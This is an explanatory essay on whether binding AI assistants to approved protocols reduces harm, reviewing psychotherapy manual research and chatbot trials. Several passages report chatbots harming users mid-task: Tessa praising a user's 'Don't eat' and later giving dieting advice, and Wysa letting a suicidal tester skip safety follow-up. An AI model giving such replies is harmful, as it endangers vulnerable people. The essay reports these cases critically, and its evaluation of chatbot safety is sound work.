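# Does Constraining an AI Assistant to an Approved Protocol Reduce Harm?

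## What does it mean to hold an assistant to an approved protocol?

An approved protocol is a written procedure, script or collection of source material that a responsible person or body has accepted for use. Surgical checklists and the treatment manuals that psychotherapists work from are examples. Developers and regulators often try to make AI assistants safe in the same way. They may let the assistant send only replies that an expert wrote in advance, have it follow the steps of a manual, or have it answer from a chosen set of documents. Whether this reduces harm is an empirical question. Psychotherapy researchers have spent decades studying a similar question about people, whether clients do better when their therapists keep closely to a manual.

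An assistant is protocol-bound if an approved protocol limits its behaviour, by whatever technical means. A protocol-bound assistant that uses rules or a decision tree to choose prewritten replies is a scripted assistant. A generative assistant composes its replies with a language model and may or may not be protocol-bound.

### An answer the script did not foresee

Tessa was a chatbot that took women at risk of an eating disorder through eight short conversations on body image, food and exercise. Researchers adapted the text from an existing prevention programme and wrote the replies in advance. *The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders* (Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues, 2022) describes an exchange in which Tessa asked for a small healthy eating goal to set before the next conversation. One user answered "Don't eat." Tessa sent the reply written for that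 point in the conversation, which told the user to take a moment for a pat on the back.

The team caught this by reading transcripts, in a review of up to 52,129 messages from 2,409 users. They replaced the praise for not eating with a line that thanked the user for thinking about the question. Chan and colleagues admit that the new line still did not address the user's not eating.

Suppose a generative assistant with a protocol had asked the same question. *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (Menzel, Schimpf and Bohné, 2026) describes one such design, a chatbot called *overit*. A language model writes each reply afresh, but at each turn it receives instructions only for the current phase of a four-phase conversation. A second call to the model checks for milestones, such as whether the user has voiced a belief that keeps the distress going. An eating-disorder assistant built this way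 could well treat "Don't eat" as a warning sign and ask about it. Whether it did would depend on the model and on whether the protocol included an instruction for that case, and no one would review the reply before the user read it.

Without a protocol, a generative assistant would answer from its general training and whatever safeguards its developer added. It might respond with care or help to plan a fast. Science News' *As teens in crisis turn to AI chatbots, simulated chats highlight risks* describes a test in which researchers simulated teenagers in crisis and found that general-purpose chatbots failed to point to a helpline or similar resource in about 25 per cent of conversations. The researchers did not run the same conversations past clinicians, so it is hard to judge how bad that rate is.

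Lee, Zhong and colleagues (2026) argue in *Can LLMs identify and repair ruptures?* that when a message does not fit a script, the mismatch shows up as an irrelevant reply or a stalled dialogue, whereas a language model hides it with a fluent, plausible reply. They are right about language models, but they seem to overestimate how visible a script's failures are. When a script responds to "Don't eat" with praise, the dialogue continues, and the exchange looks smooth to anyone who skips over what the user wrote.

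### From approval to benefit

The case for binding an assistant to a protocol is really a chain of four claims:

1. The protocol is sound: carried out properly, it helps people like this one.
2. The assistant follows the protocol.
3. The assistant applies it with skill to this person.
4. The person is better off.

Approval supports the first claim only to the extent that the approvers judged well, while evidence of adherence supports the second. An organisation can have both and still not know whether anyone benefited.

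The reply to "Don't eat" was a failure of skill, since experts had written the programme and the software followed it. Skill can also fail through too much caution. When Tessa asked another user how to handle negative talk about bodies, the user wrote of "hurting myself with these conversations". Those words triggered a crisis module, which asked about suicidal thoughts and then looped until the user left for good.

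Approval applies to a particular version of an assistant, and in a later case the people responsible for the chatbot Tessa could not agree on what that version contained. Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023) reports that the company running Tessa added a feature that could generate new answers. The chatbot then advised Sharon Maxwell, who had struggled for years with an eating disorder, to lose one to two pounds a week with a daily calorie deficit of 500 to 1,000. The researchers had not tested any generated answers. The National Eating Disorders Association, which offered Tessa to the public, says that nobody told it about the change and that it would have refused. The company's chief executive says the change was in the contract. The parties also disagree about an older reply that urged "healthy" snacks over "unhealthy" ones. The company says it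 was part of the prewritten script, but a leader of the original design team denies that her team wrote it.

### The terms, and why therapy is a useful test

A therapist might use a manual to treat a man who is too afraid of dogs to walk to work. *To manualize, or not to manualize* (Truijens, Zühlke-van Hulzen and Vanheule, 2018) explains that a manual sets out a theory of the treatment, the number and order of sessions, the content and goals of each session, and the procedures for achieving those goals. In this example, the manual prescribes exposure, which means facing the feared thing in graded steps, and forbids repeated reassurance.

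*Adherence* is how far the therapist carried out the prescribed actions and avoided the forbidden ones. Here, that means having the man stand near a dog in session four and not reassuring him. *Competence* is how skilfully and appropriately the therapist carried out the prescribed actions. A therapist who brings in a large barking dog on the first day has delivered exposure badly. *Integrity*, also called fidelity, combines adherence and competence with difference from other treatments. If a colleague listening to the recordings could not tell this therapy from general supportive talk, its integrity is low, even if a dog was present.

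*Alliance* is the bond between client and therapist and their agreement on goals and tasks. If the man likes his therapist and wants to walk to work but thinks the exercises are pointless, the alliance is weak on tasks. *Responsiveness* is adjusting to the client's needs and reactions as they emerge, for instance by postponing a step when he arrives with bad news. The *outcome* is what happens to him, in this case whether he walks to work three months later and whether his score on a fear questionnaire has dropped.

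*Retrieval grounding*, or retrieval-augmented generation, means fetching passages from a chosen collection and having the model answer from them. *Faithfulness* is how far those passages support the answer. It resembles adherence and has the same limitation, since an answer can be perfectly faithful to a passage that is out of date or does not fit the person asking.

Therapy research suits the question because the protocol is written down and the sessions are recorded, so researchers can observe these things separately. Power, Noble and colleagues (2022), in *Associations between treatment adherence-competence-integrity (ACI) and adult psychotherapy outcomes*, describe best practice as having more than one rater score a random sample of recorded sessions from every phase of the therapy, using a validated scale with its own scoring manual. Their review found 62 usable studies in which trained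 raters judged recordings or transcripts and researchers tracked client outcomes with a validated measure. Waltz, Addis and colleagues, in *Testing the integrity of a psychotherapy protocol*, had earlier urged researchers to check both that therapists followed the manual and that they did the therapy competently, because otherwise researchers cannot tell what a trial tested.

Health authorities have already acted on the belief that protocols help. NICE, which issues clinical guidance in England, told services to base psychological treatments on the relevant manuals. Truijens and colleagues point out that this requirement rests on the assumption that therapy works better with a manual.

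The comparison is limited because therapists fill the gaps in a manual with ordinary judgement, often without noticing, and a scripted program can't. Power and colleagues also excluded therapy by internet and telephone, so their evidence covers only in-person therapy.

### What counts as harm

The most familiar harm is deterioration, meaning that someone ends treatment with more severe symptoms than they had at the start. *In the Absence of Effects*, a study of internet-based therapy, cites estimates that roughly 5 to 10 per cent of people in treatment for depression or anxiety deteriorate. Not all of these cases should be attributed to the treatment, because, as *No pain, no gain revisited* notes, some people may already have been getting worse or had something bad happen to them outside therapy. People in treatment are also less likely to deteriorate than people on a waiting list.

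An adverse event is an unwanted event during or after treatment, such as a hospital admission, whether or not the treatment caused it. *Adverse effects of psychotherapy*, the plan for a systematic review, divides events that treatment is suspected of causing into side effects, which come from treatment the therapist applied correctly, and malpractice reactions, which come from treatment applied wrongly. Closer adherence to a protocol should reduce malpractice reactions, but it does not prevent side effects, and if the protocol is bad it will produce more of them.

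People can also be harmed by acting on wrong information, or on correct information they misunderstand. The protocol for a trial of *A WeChat-based, expert knowledge-constrained artificial intelligence health education intervention* for surgery patients lists inappropriate self-management and delayed medical consultation among the events to monitor.

The remaining kind of harm, the loss of help that a person needed, is the hardest to detect. Common Sense Media's *AI Mental Health Apps* reports tests from early 2026 in which researchers posed as teenagers. When a tester expressed suicidal intent, the app Wysa offered options including "You misunderstood". Testers who chose it could move straight to another topic, with no further question about their safety. The option was part of the app's design, so this could happen even when the app followed its protocol exactly. People can also lose help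 outside a conversation. The National Eating Disorders Association closed a human helpline that had run for more than twenty years while it promoted Tessa, though it later called the two decisions separate. Tessa's transcripts could not show what happened to the people who would have called the helpline.

### Reading the numbers

A correlation, written *r*, measures how closely two things go together on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no straight-line relation. Power and colleagues found a correlation of 0.17 between competence and outcome in studies that did not account for which clients shared a therapist. Squaring 0.17 gives the share of the variation in outcomes that goes along with competence, about 3 per cent. The correlation does not show that competence caused the outcomes, because therapists may look more skilful with clients who are improving anyway.

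A standardised difference, written *d*, is the gap between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individuals spread around the average. In the trial of the chatbot *overit*, scores on a breakup distress scale fell by 9.23 points among people who used it and by 3.68 among people who only filled in surveys. The gap is 5.55 points and the pooled standard deviation is about 8, so *d* is about 0.70. Menzel and colleagues write it as −0.70 because lower scores are better on a distress scale. By a common rule of thumb, a *d* of 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. A related figure, *g*, is *d* with a slight correction for small samples. Correlations and *d* can be roughly converted into each other. For example, a correlation of 0.17 corresponds to a *d* of about 0.34.

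Any such figure is an estimate, and a confidence interval shows how rough it is. The main analysis of the *overit* trial put the chatbot's advantage at 5.36 points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 3.03 to 7.69. Loosely, the interval covers the possible true values that fit the data reasonably well. Strictly, if researchers repeated the study many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95 in 100 of the intervals would contain the true value. When an interval includes zero, the data are compatible with no effect. An interval that excludes zero can still be wide. The largest correlation Power and colleagues report is 0.23, for integrity, but its interval runs from 0.01, which is practically nothing, to 0.43, which is substantial.

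### The average and the worst case

All these figures describe groups, and a group can improve on average while some of its members are harmed. Tessa, the chatbot whose script had praised "Don't eat", did a modest amount of good on average. *Effectiveness of a chatbot for eating disorders prevention* (2021) reports a trial in which 700 women at high risk received either the scripted programme or a place on a waiting list. Concerns about weight and shape fell more in the chatbot group, with a *d* of −0.20 at three months and −0.19 at six. The odds of remaining free of a clinical eating disorder at six months were 2.13 times as high as on the waiting list (95 per cent confidence interval 1.26 to 3.59). Depression and anxiety did not differ between the groups.

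Similarly, the average improvement of nine points in the *overit* trial does not show how many users failed to improve. Of those who used the chatbot and answered the follow-up, 84.8 per cent had lower distress after a week, against 68.5 per cent of the comparison group. The remaining chatbot users who answered, about one in seven, stayed the same or got worse.

Rare harms are even harder to detect. Suppose a bad reply seriously harms one user in 1,000. If half of the 700 women used Tessa, the trial had about a 70 per cent chance of containing no such case. Among a million users, about a thousand would be seriously harmed. Numbers of that size are realistic for general-purpose assistants. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (Diel, Torous and colleagues, 2026) cites an OpenAI estimate that about 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's users, more than a million people, show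 signs of severe mental distress.

A protocol might prevent the worst replies without improving the average outcome, and could even worsen the average by making ordinary conversations stiff. It might also improve the average through one good exercise while exposing every user to problems its designers did not foresee. Most trials are designed to detect a change in the average, and many do little to track harms that the average can hide. *How have contemporary studies evaluating self-help digital mental health interventions* reports that, among studies of digital self-help for young people, only 32.4 per cent described how they assessed adverse events and 21.6 per cent reported them as outcomes.

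## Does therapy work better with a manual?

Most of the evidence for manualised therapy comes from trials that do not test whether the manual itself helps. These trials typically compare therapy delivered from a manual with a waiting list. Researchers use the manual to give every client the same treatment, so that they can attribute any difference in results to that treatment. Such a trial can show that the therapy works, but not whether the same therapists would have done worse without the manual. Testing that requires comparing a therapy with a manual to the same kind of therapy without one. Truijens and colleagues searched for such studies and found six, although the American Psychological Association recognised more than 350 manualised treatments by 2015.

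### Six direct comparisons

One of the six studies favoured the manual, three found no difference and two favoured treatment without it.

The result in the manual's favour comes from Schulte, Künzel and colleagues, who in 1992 compared two versions of cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT) for phobias. CBT is a family of treatments that work on habits of thought and action. In one version, a manual fixed the techniques and their order before the therapist knew anything about the client's fears. In the other, the therapist first worked out what set off and maintained the client's fear, then chose techniques to suit. Clients treated from the manual did better, but individually planned treatments that included direct exposure worked just as well.

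Truijens and colleagues conclude that exposure made the difference rather than the manual, and their abstract counts none of the six studies as support for manuals. That seems too strict because, as they note, therapists are often reluctant to use exposure. If a manual gets them to use it, the manual helps their clients, even if the benefit comes from the exposure. The explanation is also less certain because therapists without the manual chose which clients received exposure, and they may have chosen people who were likely to do well anyway.

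Schulte (1996) later noted in *Tailor-Made and Standardized Therapy* that several studies, including the one on phobias, had failed to show any advantage from choosing treatments by individual analysis, and that for some disorders the diagnosis is enough to decide the treatment. Schulte argued that therapists should standardise their techniques as far as possible, but that they still have to turn a general rule into something a particular person can do, and keep that person willing to do it. For the man who is afraid of dogs, the diagnosis is enough to recommend exposure, but his therapist must still decide which dog to use and when.

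The better known of the two results against manuals comes from a bulimia trial, *Does individualization matter?* (Ghaderi, 2006). Ghaderi randomly assigned fifty patients to CBT from a manual or to a more individualised version, which the therapist based on a continuing analysis of what kept the patient's problem going. Both groups improved, but eight of the ten patients who did not respond had been treated from the manual. Patients in the individualised group were also more likely to have stopped bingeing and were less troubled about eating and body shape, though the groups did not differ on most other measures.

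The split of eight against two is based on small numbers. If the two groups were the same size, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about seven times in a hundred. The individualised treatment also covered more than the manual, so the patients who did better may have benefited from the extra content rather than the tailoring. Ghaderi describes the effects as moderate and asks for a larger replication in which the assessors do not know who received which treatment.

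The other study that favoured tailoring compared scripted hypnosis with individually adapted hypnosis for irritable bowel syndrome. The three that found no difference covered obsessive-compulsive disorder, addiction and group therapy for sex offenders. In the addiction study, some clients received CBT with a manual, some received CBT without one, and some saw therapists whom the researchers had told to avoid CBT techniques. All three groups did about equally well, which suggests that for these clients neither the manual nor the techniques in it made much difference.

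The phobia and bulimia trials suggest that a manual can help by making sure therapists use an effective technique, and that it may fail people whose problems fall outside its plan. It is hard to conclude more from six studies. Only three met at least four of the five quality criteria used by Truijens and colleagues, and of those, one had a result for the manual, one had a result against it and one found no difference. When a small trial finds no difference, that is also weak evidence that the two approaches work equally well. With 25 people in each group, researchers have a good chance of detecting only a large gap, a *d* of about 0.8.

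The review's search, which ended in March 2016, found six studies. They do not include *Individualized versus standardized therapy* (Emmelkamp, Bouman and Blaauw, 1994), a trial that compared tailor-made with standardised treatment for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder.

### Comparing across studies

Because there were so few direct comparisons, Truijens and colleagues turned to eight meta-analyses, which pool the results of many earlier studies. Each compared the effects of therapies with manuals to the effects of therapies without them, as measured in separate trials. Three found larger effects with manuals, four found no difference and one found larger effects without them. Two of the eight covered treatments for anger, and they reached different conclusions.

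This evidence is weaker than it looks, even though it draws on far more clients. Nobody randomly assigned the trials to use a manual, so those that used one may also have had better-trained therapists, closer supervision or milder cases, any of which could raise or lower the effect. The trials also differed in what they compared therapy with. Therapy looks more effective when compared with a waiting list than with another active treatment, so a meta-analysis that mixes the two may reflect the choice of comparison as much as the presence of a manual. Only four of the eight meta-analyses included only randomised trials. Of the three that left out comparisons with other active treatments, one favoured therapy with a manual, one favoured therapy without one and one found no difference.

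### Choosing from approved parts

In modular treatment, experts approve a set of components, and the therapist chooses which to use and when instead of following a fixed order. The best-studied example is MATCH, a programme for children with anxiety, depression or conduct problems, which its developers later extended to cover trauma. They took procedures from established manuals and made each a free-standing module, such as calming oneself, changing negative thoughts or giving praise. A flowchart for each problem sets out a default order and the permitted departures from it. For example, if an anxious child is too unmotivated to practise facing a feared situation, the therapist can use the modules on praise and rewards before returning to the practice. If disruptive behaviour interferes with treating a child's depression, the therapist can use modules from the conduct section until the behaviour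 settles.

In *Testing Standard and Modular Designs for Psychotherapy* (2012), Weisz, Chorpita and colleagues randomly assigned 84 therapists in Massachusetts and Hawaii to one of three approaches. Some used three standard manuals, one each for anxiety, depression and conduct problems. Some used MATCH, which contained the same procedures in modular form. The rest continued with their usual care. The therapists treated 174 children aged 7 to 13, and the researchers telephoned the children and their parents every week to score the children's problems on a 24-point scale.

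The researchers estimated that scores fell over a year by 4.8 points with MATCH, 2.8 with usual care and 2.3 with the standard manuals. MATCH was reliably better than both alternatives. The standard manuals were no better than usual care, even though their treatments had good evidence behind them and therapists followed them closely. Recordings showed that 93 per cent of session content in the standard group came from the manuals, against 8 per cent in usual care.

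Both groups of therapists trained together and had weekly consultations with the project's supervisors, so extra support does not explain why MATCH did better than the standard manuals. The MATCH therapists used their freedom to include procedures for more than one kind of problem in half of their cases, compared with 2 per cent in the standard group. The children had an average of 2.7 diagnoses, so a manual written for a single disorder was unlikely to cover all their problems.

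MATCH's lead over the standard manuals did not clearly last. *Long-Term Outcomes for the Child STEPs Randomized Effectiveness Trial* (Chorpita, Weisz and colleagues, 2013) followed the same children for two years. Symptoms had improved faster with MATCH than with usual care, but the difference between MATCH and the standard manuals was no longer statistically reliable. The three groups also did not differ reliably in how well the children managed at school, with other people and in looking after themselves. Three of the researchers stood to earn money from a later edition of the MATCH manual.

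### The later MATCH trials

A second trial favoured MATCH. *Child STEPs in California* (2017) compared it with a county's own mix of evidence-based treatments in 138 young people. Caregivers' reports showed clinical improvement in 60 per cent of the MATCH group and 36.7 per cent of the comparison group, and MATCH took fewer sessions.

But a later American trial, the third, found no benefit over usual care among 156 young people. *Effect of Clinician Training in the Modular Approach to Therapy for Children* (Merry, Hopkins and colleagues, 2020) analysed 200 young people in New Zealand and found almost identical improvement in the two groups (standardised difference 0.00, 95 per cent confidence interval −0.27 to 0.28). That interval rules out an advantage as large as the one in the first trial. The groups did not differ reliably in serious or moderate adverse events either.

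*The modular approach to therapy for youths* (Hukkelberg, Torsheim and colleagues, 2024) reports a Norwegian trial that also found no reliable difference. The trial is less informative because the researchers recruited only 121 young people, fewer than planned, and many missed the later assessments. Anxiety, low mood and related problems fell somewhat more with usual care on one checklist that parents filled in, but parents' ratings of their child's main problems tended to favour MATCH. Hukkelberg and colleagues call the result inconclusive, which seems right.

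Researchers in these trials also measured how much of each session matched the approved treatments.

| Trial | Young people | Approved content with MATCH | Approved content in comparison group | Did MATCH give better results? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weisz and colleagues | 174 | 83% | 8% | Yes |
| *Child STEPs in California* | 138 | – | 7–8% | Yes |
| Third American trial | 156 | 67% | 27% | No |
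| Merry and colleagues | 200 | 80% | 57% | No |
| Hukkelberg and colleagues | 121 | 75% | 54% | No reliable difference |

The explanation Merry and colleagues suggest is that New Zealand had spent two decades training its clinicians in evidence-based methods, so therapists giving usual care already did much of what MATCH prescribes. Perhaps 57 per cent is enough to get most of the benefit, while 8 per cent is not. The Norwegian figures are consistent with this, since for anxiety and depression, therapists who had not been trained in MATCH used its strategies about as often as those who had.

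The explanation cannot be complete, though. Usual care in the third American trial contained only 27 per cent approved content and still did as well as MATCH. More seriously, treatment with the standard manuals in the first trial contained 93 per cent approved content and did no better than usual care, which contained 8 per cent. If the amount of approved content were what mattered, the children treated with standard manuals should have improved the most. Either the freedom to rearrange the treatment mattered a good deal in that trial, or MATCH's early lead was partly due to chance. It is hard to say which, because none of the later trials repeated the comparison with standard manuals under the same training and supervision.

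How much safer a protocol makes an AI assistant also depends on what the assistant would do without it. If the assistant already does most of what the protocol requires, as the New Zealand therapists did, the protocol may add little. But a protocol could help a good deal if it requires an effective but uncomfortable step that the assistant tends to avoid, as some therapists avoid exposure.

A trial closer to that situation would teach the manual to only some of a group of ordinary practitioners. *Transfer of manualized CBT for social phobia into clinical practice (SOPHO-PRAX)* describes such a design. Researchers randomly assign 36 private practitioners to training in a manual for social phobia or to no special training, then compare outcomes for 162 of their patients. Because social phobia has a well-tested manual, the design depends little on whether the protocol is sound and isolates the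 effect of imposing it.

### Do manuals make therapists more alike?

A manual could matter without changing the average result if it stopped the weakest therapists from doing badly. Researchers study this by measuring how much of the variation in clients' outcomes is associated with which therapist they saw, and they usually find about 5 per cent. The difference for clients can still be large. *Differential between-therapist effects in more versus less standardized therapies for depression* (2024) cites a study by Saxon and Barkham in which 77 per cent of the clients of above-average therapists recovered, compared with 46 per cent of the clients of below-average ones.

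The 2024 paper reanalyses a Dutch trial in which adults with depression received sixteen sessions of either CBT or psychodynamic therapy, which explores the patterns in relationships that underlie a person's depression. The CBT manual set out the content of each session, while the psychodynamic therapists worked more flexibly from general principles. The reanalysis covered 254 patients and 59 therapists, and used three outcome measures. Differences between therapists accounted for 2 to 6 per cent of the variation in outcomes in CBT and 10 to 16 per cent in psychodynamic therapy.

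The gap was statistically reliable on only one of the three measures. For clinician-rated depression, differences between therapists explained 2 per cent of the variation in CBT and 16 per cent in psychodynamic therapy, and the 95 per cent interval for the gap ran from 3 to 29 percentage points. For self-rated depression, the figures were 6 and 16 per cent, but the interval ran from −16 to 28 points. For general distress, they were 4 and 10 per cent, and the interval again included zero. Fewer patients had completed the self-rated measures, and each therapist had treated only about four patients on average, so the trial could easily have missed a real difference and could also have misestimated its size.

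Even the reliable result may have little to do with manuals. The psychodynamic therapists had a published manual too, although a looser one, and no one rated recordings to check how closely either group followed theirs. CBT and psychodynamic therapy also differ in much more than structure. Psychodynamic therapy relies heavily on the relationship between therapist and client, so a therapist's personal qualities may do more to help or hurt. In addition, all 24 therapists in the CBT group were psychologists, while 23 of the 35 in the psychodynamic group were psychiatrists or were training to be.

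The first MATCH trial does not support the idea. Chorpita and colleagues found that therapists accounted for well under 1 per cent of the variation in children's outcomes, even though a third of the therapists worked without a manual. But each therapist treated only about two children, too few to show much about any one therapist.

Patients in the two Dutch treatments did about equally well on average, so if structure does make the CBT therapists' results vary less, it probably leads to fewer outstanding results as well as fewer very poor ones. A clinic worried mainly about its weakest therapists might accept that trade-off, but it would still need to count the patients who got worse under each treatment.

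## Do therapists who follow the manual more closely get better results?

Therapists who work from the same manual still differ in how closely they follow it. If the manual's techniques help, patients should on average do better when their therapists use more of them. To test this, researchers score recordings of sessions for adherence or competence, measure how much each patient improved, and correlate the two. Because researchers don't assign therapists to follow the manual closely or loosely, these correlations are weaker evidence than a randomised comparison of therapy with and without a manual. But correlational studies are far more common. Power and colleagues reviewed 62 of them, against only six direct comparisons.

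### Scoring a session from its recording

The adherence scale in *Quality of cognitive-behavioural therapy in routine psychiatric care* (Bergvall, Linde and colleagues, 2024) has 26 items, such as setting an agenda, reviewing homework and practising exposure during the session. Raters score each item from 0 (not at all) to 4 (to a very high degree).

The revised Cognitive Therapy Scale, a common competence scale for CBT, has 12 items, each scored from 0 to 6. *Cognitive therapy for depression in tuberculosis treatment*, the plan for evaluating a trial in Pakistan, defines a 0 as a skill that was absent or badly misapplied, and a 6 as excellent performance, or very good performance with a difficult patient. The pass mark is 36 out of 72.

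Adherence and competence are hard to separate. *Behavioral Nudges to Enhance Fidelity in Telehealth Sessions (BENEFITS)* describes a planned study of software that helps therapists keep to CBT, in which researchers will use the same items to measure both. They will record whether a component such as homework review was present at all, and whether it scored at least 4 out of 6, the level they treat as competent. Adherence is also partly a precondition for competence, since a rater can't judge how skilfully a therapist handled exposure if the therapist never tried it.

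Raters often disagree about competence. In *Relationships Among Patients' Interpersonal Behaviors in Sessions, Therapist Competence*, agreement between independent raters ranged from 0.51 to 0.74 depending on the session, where 1 is perfect agreement. Rating is also slow and needs expertise. *On the Road to Personalized Psychotherapy* recommends separate groups of raters for what the therapist did and how good the therapy was, and suggests scoring only part of each session to save labour. Across the studies that Power and colleagues reviewed, raters scored about 32 per cent of sessions on average, so a patient's adherence score usually describes a minority of the therapy the patient received.

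### The earlier reviews

In an early meta-analysis, *Therapist adherence/competence and treatment outcome*, Webb, DeRubeis and Barber (2010) pooled 32 samples and found almost no relationship between outcome and either adherence or competence. The average correlations were 0.02 for adherence and 0.07 for competence, neither statistically significant. One explanation they offered is that adherence and competence play little part in whether symptoms improve. They also urged caution about the averages because results varied so much between studies.

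Power and colleagues suspect that poor measurement weakened the early results. Instead of using a validated adherence scale, some researchers in the 1980s and 1990s counted how often therapists did particular things, such as how often a psychodynamic therapist interpreted the patient's feelings towards the therapist. A high count may only mean that the therapist used one technique often, not that they followed the manual closely.

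Zarafonitis-Müller, Kuhr and Bechdolf published a smaller review of seven CBT studies in 2014. As Power and colleagues report, it found a correlation of 0.24 between competence and outcome, and 0.38 when the outcome was depression. Adherence again showed no reliable link to outcome. The correlations are several times larger than those in the earlier review, but they are based on only seven studies.

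In therapy for children and teenagers, adherence has a very small but reliable link with outcome. *Systematic literature review and meta-analysis* (Collyer, Eisler and Woolgar, 2019) covered 35 studies, about half of them on behaviour problems and nearly half on family therapy. The pooled correlation between adherence and outcome was 0.096, which corresponds to 0.9 per cent of the variation in outcomes. Competence and combined fidelity had no reliable link with outcome, though competence was measured in only nine samples and combined fidelity in only five.

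Two features of that review bias the adherence figure in opposite directions, and it is hard to say which matters more. Collyer and colleagues accepted adherence ratings from clients, therapists and supervisors as well as outside observers. A parent whose son has stopped getting into trouble may well remember the therapist as more thorough, which would inflate the correlation. But when a study reported only that a result was not significant, they entered the correlation as zero, which would usually shrink the average.

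Adherence might also affect which of two therapies does better in a trial. *Allegiance and Treatment Quality as Moderators of the Comparative Effectiveness of Psychotherapy*, a meta-analysis of studies comparing humanistic therapy with other therapies, found no such effect.

### Sixty-two studies of adults

Power and colleagues took 91 correlations from the 62 studies in their review: 45 for adherence, 39 for competence and seven for integrity. They analysed these in two sets, depending on whether the original study had allowed for some patients sharing a therapist.

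If a skilled therapist treats ten patients who all do well, an ordinary analysis counts them as ten independent pieces of evidence that skill helps. But all ten results depend on one therapist, who may also be unusually warm or have an easier caseload. A hierarchical analysis groups patients by therapist, which allows for differences between therapists and gives more weight to comparisons among patients of the same therapist.

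| What raters scored | Grouping by therapist modelled? | Samples | Patients | Correlation with outcome | 95% confidence interval | I² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adherence | No | 37 | 2,015 | 0.06 | −0.03 to 0.16 | 71% |
| Adherence | Yes | 8 | 653 | 0.04 | −0.18 to 0.25 | 76% |
| Competence | No | 32 | 4,082 | 0.17 | 0.07 to 0.26 | 78% |
| Competence | Yes | 7 | 517 | 0.03 | −0.15 to 0.21 | 62% |
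| Integrity | No | 4 | 538 | 0.15 | 0.06 to 0.23 | 0% |
| Integrity | Yes | 3 | 405 | 0.23 | 0.01 to 0.43 | 77% |

On these figures, how closely a therapist followed the manual barely predicts whether the patient got better. The adherence result makes a large average benefit unlikely, but it doesn't rule out a small one, since its interval includes the 0.096 found in child therapy.

The competence result is harder to interpret. The correlation between competence and better outcomes was 0.17 in the studies that ignored grouping and 0.03 in those that modelled it. The two results are compatible, because the lower figure comes from only 517 patients and its interval runs up to 0.21. If the difference is real, the higher figure may mostly reflect other qualities of good therapists. But three of the seven competence samples that modelled grouping also controlled for alliance, compared with four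 of the 32 that ignored it, and three of the seven had a high risk of bias. If competence is mostly a stable quality of the therapist, comparing patients of the same therapist would also miss much of its effect.

The correlation for competence is higher than in the 2010 review, apparently because of newer studies. Power and colleagues had originally excluded nine correlations that were in the 2010 review. Adding them barely changed the results, which were then 0.05 for adherence and 0.17 for competence, but only two of the nine concerned competence.

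Integrity is the only measure with a reliable link in both sets. Power and colleagues argue that its correlation of 0.23, or about 5.3 per cent of the variation, could make it comparable to qualities such as empathy and alliance. That seems premature, because the figure comes from three samples with an average of about five therapists each, too few for a good estimate of how therapists differ. The original researchers also defined integrity inconsistently. Some combined adherence with competence and called the result integrity without checking whether the therapy differed from other treatments, while others gave a similar combination another name.

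Five of the seven integrity samples came from addiction treatment, where competence had a correlation of −0.11 with outcome in the same review. It is also puzzling that integrity, which is measured partly by competence, was associated with better results when competence itself was not. The negative correlation could easily be due to chance, but so could some of the positive ones.

### Where competence seems to matter more

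The last column of the table, I², estimates what share of the variation in results between samples is not due to chance. A value above 70 per cent means the samples probably differed in what was measured or in how much it mattered, so a single average doesn't show much of the variation between them.

Power and colleagues found that the correlation between adherence and outcome did not vary reliably by disorder or type of therapy, but the correlation between competence and outcome did. The correlation for competence was 0.34 for anxiety disorders, 0.25 for depression and 0.06 for trauma. By type of therapy, it was 0.37 for cognitive therapy, 0.21 for CBT and −0.05 for emotion-focused therapy, in which the therapist helps the patient to experience and work through difficult feelings.

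The effects of therapy type and patient problem are hard to separate in these comparisons, because researchers mostly studied CBT with anxious or depressed patients and emotion-focused therapy with traumatised ones. Power and colleagues suggest that competence may matter more in CBT because the therapist has more to get right. Helping a patient question a belief while staying warm and collaborative is harder than showing empathy alone. This explanation is plausible, but the subgroups are small. The anxiety figure comes from five samples, and its interval runs from 0.00 to 0.60.

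Power and colleagues acknowledge other limits of their review. They relied on each study's own label for what it had measured, and they looked only at outcomes near the end of therapy. They also ran many subgroup tests, which makes a chance finding more likely. Many of the therapists were trainees or took part in clinical trials. Trials select and supervise therapists until they are much alike, so Power and colleagues think the correlations could be larger in ordinary services.

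### How much difference is a correlation of 0.17?

The association between competence and outcome sounds negligible when expressed as 2.9 per cent of variation, but much more important as a binomial effect size display. The display assumes that half of the patients had the more competent therapists and that half of all patients did well. It adds half the correlation to 50 per cent for one group and subtracts it for the other. With a correlation of 0.17, the success rates are 58.5 per cent for patients with the more competent therapists and 41.5 per cent for the rest.

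The display is exact only if both measures have two values, such as skilled or unskilled and recovered or not, but competence and symptom scores are continuous. If both follow a bell curve and we split each at its median, the same correlation gives success rates of 55.4 and 44.6 per cent, a gap of about 11 points instead of 17.

| Measure | Correlation | Share of variation | Binomial display | Median split of bell-shaped scores |
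|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adherence | 0.06 | 0.4% | 53.0% v. 47.0% | 51.9% v. 48.1% |
| Competence | 0.17 | 2.9% | 58.5% v. 41.5% | 55.4% v. 44.6% |
| Alliance | 0.278 | 7.7% | 63.9% v. 36.1% | 59.0% v. 41.0% |

An 11-point gap would matter a great deal to patients if competence caused it. The gap for adherence is about four points, and the data are compatible with no gap.

The alliance figure comes from Flückiger (2018), a meta-analysis of research published between 1978 and 2017. Researchers usually measure alliance with a questionnaire, which might include the statement "My therapist and I respect each other". The correlation is more than four times the one for adherence, and people often cite this as a reason to put the relationship before the manual.

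Competence compares better with alliance than adherence does. Alliance scores often come from the patient, who usually rates the symptoms as well, and a patient who feels better may think better of the therapist. In the studies that Power and colleagues pooled, by contrast, outside observers rated competence. Alliance and competence also predict outcome about equally well in CBT. Bergvall and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 72 CBT studies in which the correlation with outcome was 0.20 for alliance and 0.21 for competence. Adherence predicts outcome poorly both across therapies and in CBT alone, where the correlation was −0.01.

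Competence may also overlap with alliance, since raters may be partly scoring the therapist's ability to get on with the patient. The correlation between competence and outcome was 0.19 in samples that did not control for alliance and −0.01 in the four that did. The difference was not statistically reliable, but Webb and colleagues had found the same pattern.

### Later studies in ordinary services

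So far, studies of routine care have not found stronger links between outcomes and therapists' adherence or competence than trials have. We would expect stronger links in routine care if trials make therapists too alike for the importance of adherence and competence to show.

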